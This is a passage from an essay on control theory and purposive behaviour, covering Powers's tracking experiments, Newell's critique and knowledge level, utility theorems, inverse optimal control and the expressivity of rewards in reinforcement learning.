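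Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan extended the approach to ordinary movement in 2002 with a theory called optimal feedback control. They wanted to explain why people repeatedly reach the same result by movements that are never quite the same. Suppose you have to press two buttons, one with each index finger, so that the forces add up to 10 newtons. If you aim for 5 and 5 but produce 6 and 4, the total is still right, and the best policy is to do nothing. Correcting each finger back to 5 would take effort, and because muscles are noisy, it could spoil the total. If you produce 6 and 5, the total is 1 newton too high. The correction that takes the least effort is to reduce each force by half a newton, to 5.5 and 4.5. Over many attempts, the difference between the two forces drifts while their sum stays near 10.

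Under Todorov and Jordan's minimal intervention principle, a controller corrects only the errors that interfere with the task. The principle predicts where movements should vary as well as how accurate they should be. When Todorov and Jordan asked people to move a hand through a series of targets, the path varied less from one attempt to the next at the targets than in between.

An ordinary control loop could produce the same pattern if it measured the sum of the two forces rather than each force separately. Finding out which quantity a person is controlling would then be very important.

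### Powers's hidden disturbance

William Powers made this his main experimental question. He thought engineers were wrong to draw a person's target, or reference value, as an input from outside. In a living thing the reference value is inside, and an observer can only infer it from what the creature keeps steady. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes six experiments on this theme, all with simple equipment.

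A practised subject sits at a screen holding a stick. A short bar of light, the cursor, can move up and down over a grid of dots. The cursor's position is the stick's position plus a disturbance, which a computer generates by smoothing random numbers. The subject can detect the disturbance only by its effect on the cursor. A run lasts about a minute.

In the basic version, Powers asked the subject to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. The cursor strayed by only about 2% of the full scale, and the stick's movement was a mirror image of the disturbance. Powers needed only one constant to predict the stick's position, which was where the subject held the cursor before the disturbance began. He also fitted a simulation, from which he estimated that the loop's gain was at least 30.

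Powers reports that the correlation between the stick and the disturbance was typically above 0.99 in absolute value, and that he could often reach 0.998 himself. The cursor's correlation with either of them was normally below 0.1. The subject can detect the disturbance only through the cursor, yet a psychologist who used correlation to look for the cause of the subject's hand movements would discard the cursor as irrelevant.

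Other versions changed one thing at a time. When Powers asked for a slow rhythmic motion of the cursor, the subject kept up the rhythm on the screen while his hand, which now had to cancel the disturbance as well, moved irregularly. When Powers altered the computer so that the stick had a weaker effect near the centre than at the edges, most subjects noticed nothing, although their hand movements changed to compensate. (In an extreme variant the stick worked backwards near the centre. A few people complained that it was broken, and then performed as well as anyone else.)

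The fifth experiment had four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and one stick that moved them all. The subject chose one cursor and held it still while the others wandered. Powers could identify the chosen cursor from the data because it moved much less than expected from the combined effects of the stick and its disturbance. He could then check the answer by covering cursors with a strip of cardboard. The subject lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered, but covering the other three had no effect.

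### What a correlation of 0.99 can show

One objection is that the arithmetic of the task guarantees the high correlations. The cursor's position is the stick's position plus the disturbance, so if the cursor stays near zero, the stick must be near minus the disturbance, whatever is going on in the subject's head.

An engineer could have predicted the correlation Powers found between stick and disturbance without using his theory. If k is the typical movement left in the cursor as a fraction of the typical disturbance, and this leftover movement is unrelated to the stick, as Powers found it nearly was, then the correlation has the size √(1 − k²). That gives 0.995 for someone who leaves a tenth of the disturbance uncorrected and 0.98 for someone who leaves a fifth. The disturbances were also slow, with frequencies up to roughly 0.2 cycles per second, or 1.3 radians per second. Putting that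 and the pilots' crossover frequency of 4.75 into the crossover model's formula for error gives a k of about 0.15 and a correlation of about 0.99.

Powers would have accepted much of this. He wrote that readers have understood each experiment when they realise that no other outcome is possible for a good control system. He also warned psychologists that the shape of a response may reflect the apparatus and not the person, and his experiment with the altered stick was meant to demonstrate this. But the warning applies to his own correlations. They show that the subject controlled the cursor, which the subject might have failed or declined to do, but they show almost nothing about how the subject did it.

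In a model from the 1960s, Lange assumed that a person checks the error and how fast it is changing about every 150 milliseconds, and responds each time with a burst of force in one direction or the other. The person therefore acts in jerks, like Craik's operator, rather than adjusting smoothly. Gaines reports that the model's output correlated with that of real operators at between 0.98 and 0.99. The correlations fell to between 0.8 and 0.9 when Lange compared the errors that the model and the operators left uncorrected, which are a harder test because the task does not dictate them.

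Another way to make a test harder is to fit a model in one situation and use it unchanged in another. In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) fitted a control model to a person using a stick to make a cursor follow a target that moved regularly. They then made the target move irregularly, and finally added a hidden disturbance to the cursor. With the same constants, the model predicted the stick movements accurately both times. They compared it with two other models, one in which the stimulus determines the response and one in which the mind computes a movement in advance and the muscles carry it out. Neither could predict the movements accurately unless conditions stayed the same.

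This is better evidence than a correlation from a single condition, but the rivals were weak. Bourbon and Powers built both themselves, and their "cognitive" model issued the same commands on every trial without checking the result. They took it to represent a large family of theories. They also mentioned Newell's, which they classed as a mixture of the two rivals and did not simulate, on the ground that such mixtures give the same results as the stimulus-response model. Hardly any theorist of the mind supposes that people steer with their eyes shut. (Bourbon and Powers did invite critics to supply better versions.)

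The most informative result came from a test that the model failed. Richard Marken and Powers reversed the connection between stick and cursor in the middle of a run, without a jolt that would have revealed the change. Moving the stick up, which had raised the cursor, now lowered it, so every correction made the error worse. For about 0.4 seconds, the person's cursor and the model's moved away from the target at a similar and increasing speed. The person then recovered, but the model did not. Gaines cites an independent study in which operators took a similar time, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, to adapt to changes of this kind.

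The control model explains the first 0.4 seconds strikingly well. Nobody would choose to steer away from the target faster and faster, and the arithmetic of the task doesn't require it, but a simple loop does this when its connection is reversed. This one loop doesn't explain the person's recovery, so Marken and Powers added a second loop that detects a runaway and reverses the first, a small step towards the hierarchy of loops in Powers's general theory. The repaired model matched the person, but they had designed the repair to deal with this failure, so the match is weaker evidence than the earlier predictions.

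### Who chose the target?

All the experiments on people began with an instruction. Tustin's gunners had a target to follow, the pilots had to keep the error small, and Powers's subjects had to hold something steady. McRuer and Krendel list instructions among the variables an experimenter must control, because they set the standard by which subjects judge their own performance. The wording can change how a person responds. In an earlier study that Gaines describes, McRuer and Krendel asked operators to favour either speed or accuracy. One operator behaved identically under both instructions. Another, when told to be accurate, responded less strongly and averaged the error over a period three times as long.

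Powers recognised that a subject in a tracking experiment could choose to hold the cursor an inch above the mark, just as a navigator may steer a few degrees off the compass reading to allow for magnetic north. The experimenter would see a steady error and could correct it only by stopping the run and persuading the subject to aim at the mark. Once the subject agrees, the data no longer show that he can set his own reference value.

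Some of Powers's experiments did let subjects set their own goals. When he asked a subject to hold the cursor in "some other position", the subject chose a reference value, and in a version with four cursors the subject also chose which of several goals to pursue. But Powers did not predict either choice. He measured where the subject held the cursor at the start of the run and applied his equations from there. One of his examples without an instruction works the same way. A rat presses a lever for food, and Powers supposes that it keeps its rate of feeding at some fixed level, which is found by watching the rat. If that level is two pellets a minute and each pellet takes ten presses, the rat will press twenty times a minute. If each takes twenty, it will press forty times, and if the experimenter gives it two free pellets a minute, it will stop.

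Newell thought the language of control suited only a narrow class of tasks, and Powers's last experiment shows how a simple task can involve something that language doesn't describe. He put the four cursors back on the screen and asked people to hold steady some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor, without saying which. There were at least a dozen possibilities, such as keeping two cursors level with each other while both drifted up and down. Most people were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. Once they noticed a possibility, they could control it fairly easily. The equations describe this control, but not how a person comes to notice that two cursors could be kept level.

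## What did Newell object to in control theory?

Newell, like Wiener, began with air defence, but he studied people who had to work out whose plane they were seeing, whereas Wiener's predictor needed only a plane's recent path. In the early 1950s he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, where he and a few psychologists built a simulated air defence centre. A crew of about twenty sat at radar scopes for eight hours a day. Newell told the historian Arthur Norberg (1991), in *An Interview with Allen Newell*, that the crew had to keep track of the flights, recognise which planes were hostile and decide when to send up fighters.

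The analysts who designed such centres had simple linear theories of how many planes a crew could handle, perhaps fifteen. Newell's team kept adding planes, and over a month the crews learned what they could ignore. By his account, their capacity rose by orders of magnitude.

Newell already distrusted simple tasks because of an earlier experiment, in which he gave four people an artificial problem and let them communicate only by written messages. His subjects included the logician Stephen Kleene and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out the best procedure without consulting each other and followed it. Newell concluded that the situation was too simple to bring out ordinary human behaviour. A tracking task is even simpler, since it involves only one stick and one moving spot.

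In November 1954 Newell heard the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge describe a small pattern-recognition program, and the talk convinced him that computers could process symbols of any kind. He called it a conversion experience, and it helps to explain his later objection to control theory.

### Purpose without much intelligence

Newell organized his 1983 history of artificial intelligence around disputes that had divided researchers, and he warned readers that he had taken sides in some of them. The first dispute was over whether a mechanism can have a purpose. He dated it from Descartes to the cyberneticians' 1943 paper and the movement that followed. He thought artificial intelligence had since supplied many more examples of purposeful machines, but no new kind of argument.

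Newell then separated purpose from intelligence. An agent needs a purpose to show intelligence, because it can do so only by accomplishing harder and harder tasks. Having a purpose takes very little intelligence, though, only some ability to link means to ends. He observed that animals plainly have purposes but strongly limited intelligence. In the heated-room example, a higher gain brings the room closer to the thermostat's setting, but no gain would let the thermostat work out why the heating bill has doubled.

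He also noticed that sceptics kept changing their objection. In the 1940s they denied that machines could have purposes, and in the 1950s they denied that machines could be intelligent. By the 1960s some accepted that machines might solve problems but said they could never really learn.

### Why AI and cybernetics parted

Newell thought artificial intelligence split from cybernetics mainly because the two fields described the mind differently. Cyberneticians described it with laws relating continuous variables, which are quantities such as temperature or voltage that can take any value in a range. Newell and his colleagues described it as a computer program, whose state at any moment is a structured set of symbols. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had already proposed that explaining a piece of behaviour means giving a program of simple information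 processes that generates it.

The choice matters because it affects which theories a scientist can compare. Two rival sets of equations for tracking a target can be tested against each other on the same recording. But a set of equations and a program for proving theorems share hardly any predictions, and Newell called theories from different classes "almost totally incomparable". He thought the choice also shaped a scientist's intuitions about which problems were important and which could be solved.

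The same two groups also disagreed on other issues. Researchers who used continuous variables mostly worked on machines that learned and on recognising patterns, such as printed letters, and they took ideas from the physiology of the brain. Researchers who used programs worked on games, puzzles and proofs, and took ideas from psychology. They wanted a machine that performed well, whether or not it had learned to. Both groups still attended the same conferences in the early 1960s, but by 1965 they had largely separated, one into departments of electrical engineering and the other into the new departments of computer science. In 1971 the main international conference on artificial intelligence decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

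Newell added that cybernetics "did not concern itself with problem-solving at all". This is a little unfair to Ashby, whose homeostat searched for settings that would make it stable. But it searched blindly. It could not use clues or infer that a setting that had failed once would probably fail again, and Newell was interested in the use of clues.

Newell took part in the events his history describes, and he admitted that, strictly speaking, it is illegitimate to call an intellectual dispute the cause of anything. His account still shows what he thought had happened. According to him, nobody refuted cybernetics, and he said explicitly that its decline in the United States had nothing to do with any change of opinion about purpose.

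### The passage of 1990

Newell commented directly on control theory in the second chapter of *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He had been treating the mind as what controls an organism's behaviour, which suggests the engineer's vocabulary of feedback, gain and damping. He granted that this vocabulary can describe a system as having a purpose. But he held that it applies literally only to tasks in which someone points at something or follows it with a continuous movement, and that any other use is metaphorical. He contrasted following a moving object, such as a bird in flight, with reading about birds, planning a walk and talking about it afterwards.

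When a woman follows a heron through binoculars, the error is the angle between the bird and the centre of her view. The crossover model predicts from that angle how fast she will be swinging the binoculars a moment later. Every term in the model refers to something an experimenter can measure.

Now she opens a field guide to find out whether it was a heron or a crane. She has a goal she can fail to reach, but "crane" is not a certain number of degrees away from "heron", and a guess that is twice as wrong does not call for twice the correction. One could say she is reducing her uncertainty or oscillating between two answers. That makes sense as a description, but no one can use it to calculate which page she will turn to next.

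Talking about the bird is a more awkward case for Newell, because speech is also a movement. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) applies control theory literally to speech, covering how many parts of the vocal apparatus a speaker can control independently, and how accurately and promptly the speaker reaches each motor target when something disturbs the movement. That could explain how the woman gets her tongue into position for the word "heron", even with food in her mouth, but not why she said that word. Reading also depends partly on movement, since her eyes must land on the right line of print. So most tasks have parts on both sides of the boundary that Newell drew between tasks.

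His argument from the range of tasks has this form:

1. A theory of the mind should cover the full range of what people do.
2. The language of control literally describes only continuous movements that point at or follow something.
3. People do a great deal else.
4. So a theory of the mind needs another language.

Newell stated the second premise explicitly, and the first was the theme of his book. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, a summary for other scientists to comment on, Newell (1992) listed the human activities that a single theory had to handle, from split-second responses and typing to puzzles, syllogisms, following instructions and a child's growing understanding of a balance beam. The conclusion follows from what he said, and he acted on it by describing people in terms of their knowledge and goals.

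The first premise sets a demanding standard. Anderson and Lebiere (2003), in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, later turned Newell's requirements into a checklist. They pointed out that a theory may predict the results of a memory experiment exactly and still be wrong if it also implies that people cannot keep track of the situation in a story they are reading. The crossover model has no such false implication because it makes no predictions about stories. Newell's argument counts against anyone who, like Powers, offers control theory as a complete account of the mind, but it does not count against the engineers' measurements of pilots.

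### Is control theory confined to smooth movement?

One reply is that control theory has never been limited to smooth movement towards a target. A household thermostat switches the heating either on or off, and optimal control can choose among discrete actions as well as values on a continuous scale.

As Gary Cziko recounts in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, the psychologist William James compared air bubbles with a frog. If someone holds an upturned jar in a pail of water, bubbles that rise into it stay at the top. A frog in the same position explores until it finds its way down and around the brim, then swims up to the air. James took this ability to reach the same end by varying the means as the mark of a mind.

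Suppose the top of the jar is 10 centimetres below the surface of the water and the brim is 20 centimetres below. To get out, the frog must first swim down, away from the surface. If the frog were a simple loop whose error was its depth, swimming down would increase the error, so it would press its nose against the glass indefinitely, and more gain would only make it press harder.

An optimal controller can do better. Suppose it minimises the frog's depth added up over time, and the frog swims at 5 centimetres per second. Staying put adds 10 units every second. Ignoring the short distance sideways, the swim down takes two seconds at an average depth of 15, which adds 30 units, and the swim up takes four seconds at an average depth of 10, which adds 40. The detour's total of 70 equals seven seconds of staying put, so a controller that plans more than seven seconds ahead will take the detour,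 and one that plans only five seconds ahead will stay under the glass.

Besides the frog's depth, this controller needs the position of the brim and whether the frog is inside or outside the jar, because a frog 15 centimetres down should swim down if it is inside and up if it is outside. "Inside" and "outside" are more like Newell's symbols than like quantities, and a controller that uses them and compares possible sequences of moves works much as his programs did. His programs also resembled controllers, since he listed comparing the present state with the goal state among their standard operations. So his premise is true of the vocabulary of gain and damping, but false of control theory if that includes optimal control.

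Engineers now often combine the two approaches. *Motion Planning and Continuous Control* (2022) treats search methods from research on human problem solving and feedback methods from engineering as two ways to get a robot to an object. An earlier version of its program, given a list of intermediate points, made the robot turn and then drive forward. The newer version makes the robot turn and drive at the same time and take a more natural path, even without the intermediate points. The better controller does some of what the list used to do, which suggests that there is no fixed division between jobs that need symbols and jobs that need feedback.

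None of these replies helps much with the field guide. One could describe the reader as a loop that measures whether the bird in the illustration matches the bird she saw and turns the page if it doesn't. The loop is trivial, and all the difficulty is in the measurement, which control theory ordinarily takes as given. John Flach, an engineering psychologist sympathetic to control theory, made a related complaint in *Sensemaking* (2004). He argued that the picture of a person as a servomechanism reduces observation to separating a signal from noise, and so neglects the work of figuring out what a situation means. He wanted to drop the picture but keep the mathematics, which he expected to become more important as researchers took up harder problems.

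### Neural networks and levels of description

Newell's 1983 classification put feedback loops on the continuous side, along with statistical and probabilistic systems and networks of excitation and inhibition. The language models of the 2020s are such networks, with billions of adjustable numbers, and they do the things that he contrasted with following a bird. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how AI agents built on them read instructions, revise plans and check their progress against a goal. If Newell had claimed that only a system designed around explicit symbols could read or plan, these models would be counterexamples.

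Language models do not refute what Newell wrote about the language of control. Some systems, such as rivers, consist of continuous quantities but are not control loops. Nobody predicts a language model's next sentence from its gain and phase margin, and people who use one describe it much as Newell would have, by what it seems to know and what it is trying to do. The models also take in and put out words and run as programs on digital computers, so they do not fit neatly into a division between symbolic and continuous systems. Newell seems to have expected the matter to stay open. He dated the dispute between the two kinds of system from 1955 and gave no end date, and his list of issues for 1980 included a new attempt at neural systems.

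Another reply is that a mechanism can produce behaviour that the terms used for the mechanism can't describe. A bank's computer charges for an overdraft through changes of voltage alone, though "overdraft" can't be defined in volts. Similarly, the woman with the field guide might be made entirely of feedback loops, even though "gain" and "damping" are useless for describing what she is reading.

Newell could have accepted this. In the 1983 history he described a computer at the levels of its circuits, its logic and its program, and called all three "equally comprehensive". He also matched circuits with the continuous description of a mind and programs with the symbolic one. So by his own account, a continuous description need not leave anything out. He preferred programs because they help a scientist see how an intelligent system is organised. That is a good reason for choosing a language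 of description, but it does not show what the brain is made of. Powers's claim that loops of one general kind produce all human behaviour is about mechanism, and the 1990 passage does not settle whether it is true.

### Did Newell argue that people set their own goals?

A second argument often goes under Newell's name:

1. A control loop acts on a target that something outside the loop supplies.
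2. People supply their own targets.
3. So people are not just control loops.

This argument is a reconstruction, because a limited search of Newell's writings found no direct statement of it. None of the 36 issues listed in his 1983 history concerns where goals come from. The nearest passage is about the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, who are intelligent but lack emotions and "independently felt wants". Newell was reporting a common belief about how machines differ from people, and he added that it had not played a major role in artificial intelligence. One of his 1990 requirements for a theory of the mind, as listed in Wikipedia's article on *Unified Theories of Cognition*, is that a mind should operate autonomously within a social community. But an agent can be autonomous in the sense of needing no operator and still pursue a goal that somebody gave it. *The Knowledge Level* (1981),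 which describes agents by their knowledge and goals, does not state the argument in this form either.

Cziko comes close to the opposite complaint, that Newell had no place for purpose. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* opens with a line from Newell's 1990 book, that one can treat the mind as "one big monster response function" running from the environment and the organism's whole past to its future actions. Cziko sets it beside a passage from James to show how far psychology had moved away from purpose. But a response function can contain a goal. The thermostat's controller, for example, is a response function that takes in the room temperature p and puts out heat in proportion to 20 − p, where 20 is the target. Newell's line therefore allows for purpose, though it makes the goal easy to overlook. He also required a theory of the mind to account for goal-oriented behaviour, so the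 line is poor evidence that he had given up on purpose.

Newell might not have wanted to use the argument from goal-setting. In his 1983 account of how AI programs search for a solution, the program compares its present state with a "posited goal-state", which someone has to supply. In a chess program, for example, the programmers set the goal of checkmate. If needing a supplied target disqualifies the thermostat as a model of the mind, it counts equally against the chess program.

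The argument also has an internal problem. Its first premise is true of a single loop, such as the heated room, but "outside the loop" need not mean outside the person. A pocket calculator can add two ten-digit numbers even though none of its transistors can do so alone. Similarly, several loops might together do what no single loop can, with one supplying the target for another. At most, it follows that a person is not a single loop, which hardly anyone has disputed.

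The second premise is as ambiguous as the phrase "setting a goal". People change their reference values and derive subgoals, but so do some heating controllers. The premise distinguishes people from such devices only if it means that people give themselves new final ends, which is much harder to establish.

### A restatement from 2026

Ferreira's 2026 theoretical paper contains a more careful version of the objection. Ferreira argues that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour relative to a target once that target is active, but not which of several possible targets becomes active, or whether the system should act at all rather than ask, wait or do nothing. Ferreira calls this the activation problem.

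The example is a personal assistant program that detects three things within a few minutes: a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. A sensible assistant would pass on the warning now, suggest some exercise at the next pause, and summarise the messages later. If one of the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, the assistant would pass that on first and could send the warning to a colleague.

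A control theorist might answer that the assistant needs only a number for each concern, perhaps the size of the error multiplied by a weight for its importance, and should deal with the largest. Comparing these numbers is easy, but producing them is hard, as with the field guide. Suppose the warning scores 12, the lack of exercise 4 and the school messages 1, which puts them in the right order. The message about the hospital arrives through the same channel as the other school messages and may be no longer than they are, but its score has to jump from 1 to more than 12 because of what it means. Someone could add a rule for the word "hospital", but that rule would also raise the score of a message about the school choir visiting one.

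This claim is narrower and better than the argument from goal-setting. It concerns the choice of which goal to pursue now, which people make all day long, and it does not depend on anyone inventing a new final end. Ferreira also applies it to both sides of Newell's old division. Symbolic AI tended to start from a given goal or problem, and later programs that could hold an intention over time still needed something to determine when to act on it. Ferreira proposes a design to fill this gap but reports no experiments to show that it works. The assistant would decide when its user's concerns call for action, but the concerns would still come from the user.

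## Is pursuing a goal the same as optimising?

An assistant program that gives each of its user's concerns a number and acts on the largest is an optimiser. In August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell described agents that pursue goals without looking for the best way to reach them. He disagreed with a common view in economics and AI research that every agent with goals optimises, or at least behaves as if it did. *AI Magazine* published the address in 1981 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982.

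### The knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell started from the levels at which engineers describe a computer, such as its circuits, logic and program. He proposed another level above the program, at which the system is an agent with goals, actions it can take and a body to take them with. The agent processes knowledge, which Newell called the "medium" of this level, much as a logic circuit processes bits. How the agent stores its knowledge is described at the program level.

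People describe each other this way all the time. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect her to arrive and are puzzled if she doesn't. We don't need a theory of her brain to do this. Newell explained that an observer takes on the other person's goals, looks at the surroundings they share, and works out what he would do.

The law of behaviour at this level is the principle of rationality: an agent selects any action that it knows will bring about one of its goals. Newell compared it with laws in physics, such as that light takes the path of least time. Such laws usually pick out a least or greatest value, but his principle has no built-in notion "of optimal or best" and only connects actions to goals through what the agent knows.

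Suppose a man wants to reach the station by noon, and he knows that the bus would get him there at 11:58 and the tram at 11:40. Newell's principle selects both as candidates. He called this the equipotence of acceptable actions, meaning that every action that reaches the goal serves it equally well. Now suppose the man also wants to post a parcel, and only the tram passes a post office. Newell added a rule that an agent prefers to satisfy two goals together, so the man keeps only the actions that are candidates for both goals and takes the tram. A wish to save money or effort is another goal that can narrow the choice in the same way, so the man can be thrifty without optimising anything.

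These rules give no answer if the tram stops running and no remaining route serves both goals. Newell then allowed the agent to prefer one goal to another, where the preference does not depend on how either goal serves a further one. When results are uncertain, he allowed the agent to use expected values or to keep the worst possible loss small. He took all of this from decision theory and game theory. But he denied that adding more rules would eventually produce a principle that always determines the action.

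### The lady or the tiger

His example was Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* In Newell's retelling, a king catches his daughter's lover and sends him into an arena to open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a lady he will marry. The princess learns what is behind each door and that the lady is her chief rival. She nods slightly towards one door, and he goes straight to it. The story ends with the question of which door she chose.

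The princess wants her lover to live and doesn't want her rival to have him. She already knows what is behind both doors, so more knowledge would not help her. Newell concluded that we could not work out what she did from a complete description of her knowledge and goals. "The dilemma belongs to the princess", he wrote, and not to the scientist describing her. He called the knowledge level radically incomplete, because whole ranges of behaviour may have no explanation at that level. Processes below that level determined her choice, and Newell later modelled such processes in a program called Soar.

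An economist might reply that the princess must have preferred one door, because she nodded towards it. In a footnote, Newell granted that one can construct a formal system of utilities (numbers that measure how much an agent wants each outcome) that determines every choice. But such a system assumes that the agent already has preferences covering every combination of circumstances, and these specify the choices directly. He thought that this "actually abandons the enterprise" of getting from goals to actions through knowledge of the situation. We would infer from the princess's nod whether she preferred the lady or the tiger, so we could explain either choice, but only after she had made it.

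Newell's own theory is open to a similar charge. He defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour. An observer could therefore explain why a man walked fully dressed into a lake by supposing that he wanted wet shoes. Newell had a partial defence, because the agent's knowledge is mostly about surroundings that the observer can also inspect, and its goals are fairly stable, so the observer can infer them from earlier behaviour or, with adults, sometimes ask. Later behaviour can then show that a goal was wrongly ascribed. Newell also named cases that his description handles badly, such as predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. Later behaviour can also contradict a utility function fixed in advance, so the footnote's objection is strongest against utilities that we fill in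 afterwards.

### What consistent preferences rule out

The best defence of utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state its four conditions, which in words are:

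- Completeness: the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

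An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

With only two outcomes, this would tell us very little about the princess. Suppose there is a third, in which her lover escapes and stays with her, and that she likes this best and the tiger least. We give escape a utility of 1 and the tiger 0. We then offer her an escape plan that leads to the tiger if it fails, and vary its chance of success until she finds it as good as the lady's door. If that happens at 70%, the lady has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict other choices. She should prefer the lady's door to an escape plan with a 60% chance of success. She should also prefer an even chance between escape and the lady,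 which is worth 0.85, to an escape plan with an 80% chance. If she chooses otherwise, either she does not have these preferences or she does not meet the four conditions.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky became famous for experiments in which people's choices sometimes departed from the expected utility model. Those choices are a problem for the claim that people maximise expected utility, but they also show that the claim has content, because an empty claim would have fitted them too.

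The princess's case most challenges the completeness condition. Being indifferent between two options is different from having no ranking of them. Suppose that she can't decide, and then learns that the lady and her lover would live far away, which makes the lady's door slightly more bearable. If she had been indifferent, she would now choose that door. If she still can't decide, she probably has no ranking of the two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a single scale of reward can encode only goals that an agent can compare and measure in common units.

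The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome. Suppose a man swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a pear, and the pear for an apple, paying a penny each time. He ends up with the apple he started with and three pence poorer, so his preferences seem circular. But an apple at the start and an apple after three swaps could count as different outcomes, in which case his preferences aren't circular and he may simply like variety. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the outcomes are whole histories, the four conditions allow every possible ordering of them.

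They also give a recipe that works for any fixed rule of behaviour that names one action for each situation. The agent gets +1 whenever it does what the rule prescribes and −1 otherwise, so following the rule maximises its total. This formalises Newell's footnote, and it would also show that a falling stone maximises how closely it follows the law of gravity.

So utility constrains behaviour only if we limit what the utility values may depend on, and it predicts behaviour only if we fix those values in advance.

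### When is a control loop optimal?

Control engineers had already met this problem, which they call the inverse problem of optimal control. Optimal control starts with a cost function and finds the actions that minimise it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started with a rule for acting and looked for the cost functions that would make it optimal. In 1964, Rudolph Kalman asked when a linear feedback loop is optimal for at least one cost function of the usual quadratic form.

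The smallest version has one measured quantity, x, such as a cursor's distance from its target. It changes at the rate

x′ = ax + bu

where u is the control action and b is how strongly it works. The number a describes what happens without any control. If a is negative, x shrinks by itself, as the difference between a warm room and the cold air outside does when the heating is off. If a is positive, x grows, like the lean of a broom balanced on a hand. The controller applies u = −kx, so k is its gain. Let the cost be the total over time of qx² + ru², where q is the price of error and r, which is positive, is the price of effort. The loop can minimise such a cost only if

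q/r = k² − 2ak/b

Take a cursor that stays where it is when left alone, so that a = 0, with b = 1 and k = 2. The formula gives q/r = 4, and a little algebra confirms it. Set r = 1, so that the cost at each moment is 4x² + u². Because x′ = u, the quantity x² changes at the rate 2xu, and we can rewrite the cost as

4x² + u² = (u + 2x)² − 2 × (rate of change of x²)

The last term adds up to 2 over the time the error takes to fall from 1 to zero, whatever the controller does. The squared term can't be negative, and it is zero when u = −2x. The loop therefore achieves the lowest possible cost, 2. A gain of 1 or 4 would give a cost of 2.5.

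But a gain of 2 is not special. With a = 0, a loop with a gain of 3 minimises a cost with q/r = 9, and one with a gain of 0.1 minimises a cost with q/r = 0.01. If x shrinks by itself and b is positive, every positive gain also minimises some cost of this form. An engineer could therefore pick a positive gain for a room heater at random and truthfully call the result optimal.

The broom, by contrast, can be brought upright by a gain that isn't optimal for any q. With a = b = 1, the loop is stable for any gain above 1, so a gain of 1.5 works. But the formula gives q/r = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, a negative weight on error. With r = 1 and a starting error of 1, the total penalty is 2.25 + q for a gain of 1.5 and 2 + q/2 for a gain of 2. The higher gain has the lower penalty for every q that isn't negative, because the lower gain takes longer to bring the broom upright and so requires effort for longer.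 A negative q doesn't make 1.5 optimal either, because it would reward error, and the best action would then be to let the broom fall.

*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, describes a general test found by Kalman. Under his assumptions, a loop is optimal only if feedback makes it less sensitive to variations in its own components. The gain of 1.5 fails this test, because a 1% change in the controller's strength alters the loop's steady response to a command by about 2%. The claim that the broom's loop minimises a squared cost can therefore be tested, and it is false for gains between 1 and 2.

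The claim becomes empty again if we allow more kinds of cost. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so the gentle loop minimises it perfectly. Obermayer and Muckler remark that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under a suitably chosen cost.

Obermayer and Muckler also applied the inverse method to people. They took equations that earlier researchers had fitted to human tracking, ignored the reaction delay, and calculated the cost functions that the operators would have been minimising. When the stick set the cursor's position, the weight on error relative to effort ranged from about 7 to about 507, depending on the target's motion. In a set of eight more complicated cases, each had at least one negative weight. They suggested that the operators might have been minimising something other than squared terms, or responding to a rate of change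 that the fitted equations left out. Adding a rate-of-change term to one of the problem cases produced an acceptable cost function.

We learn little about what an operator is trying to do from a penalty that has to change seventyfold from one target to the next. Even a penalty that fits well need not be the only one that does. Obermayer and Muckler cite a 1958 result by Sherman on predicting signals whose random variation follows a bell curve. The predictor that minimises the squared error also minimises any other symmetrical penalty that rises with the size of the error, so nobody could tell from its behaviour which of these penalties its designer had in mind.

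### What a reward can express

The same question arises in reinforcement learning, a way of training programs in which the program gets a number, the reward, after each step and learns to make the total large. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, observes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Researchers use the word "goal" inconsistently. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), they use it both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon.

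Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. The task could be a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, or a ranking of possible histories. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

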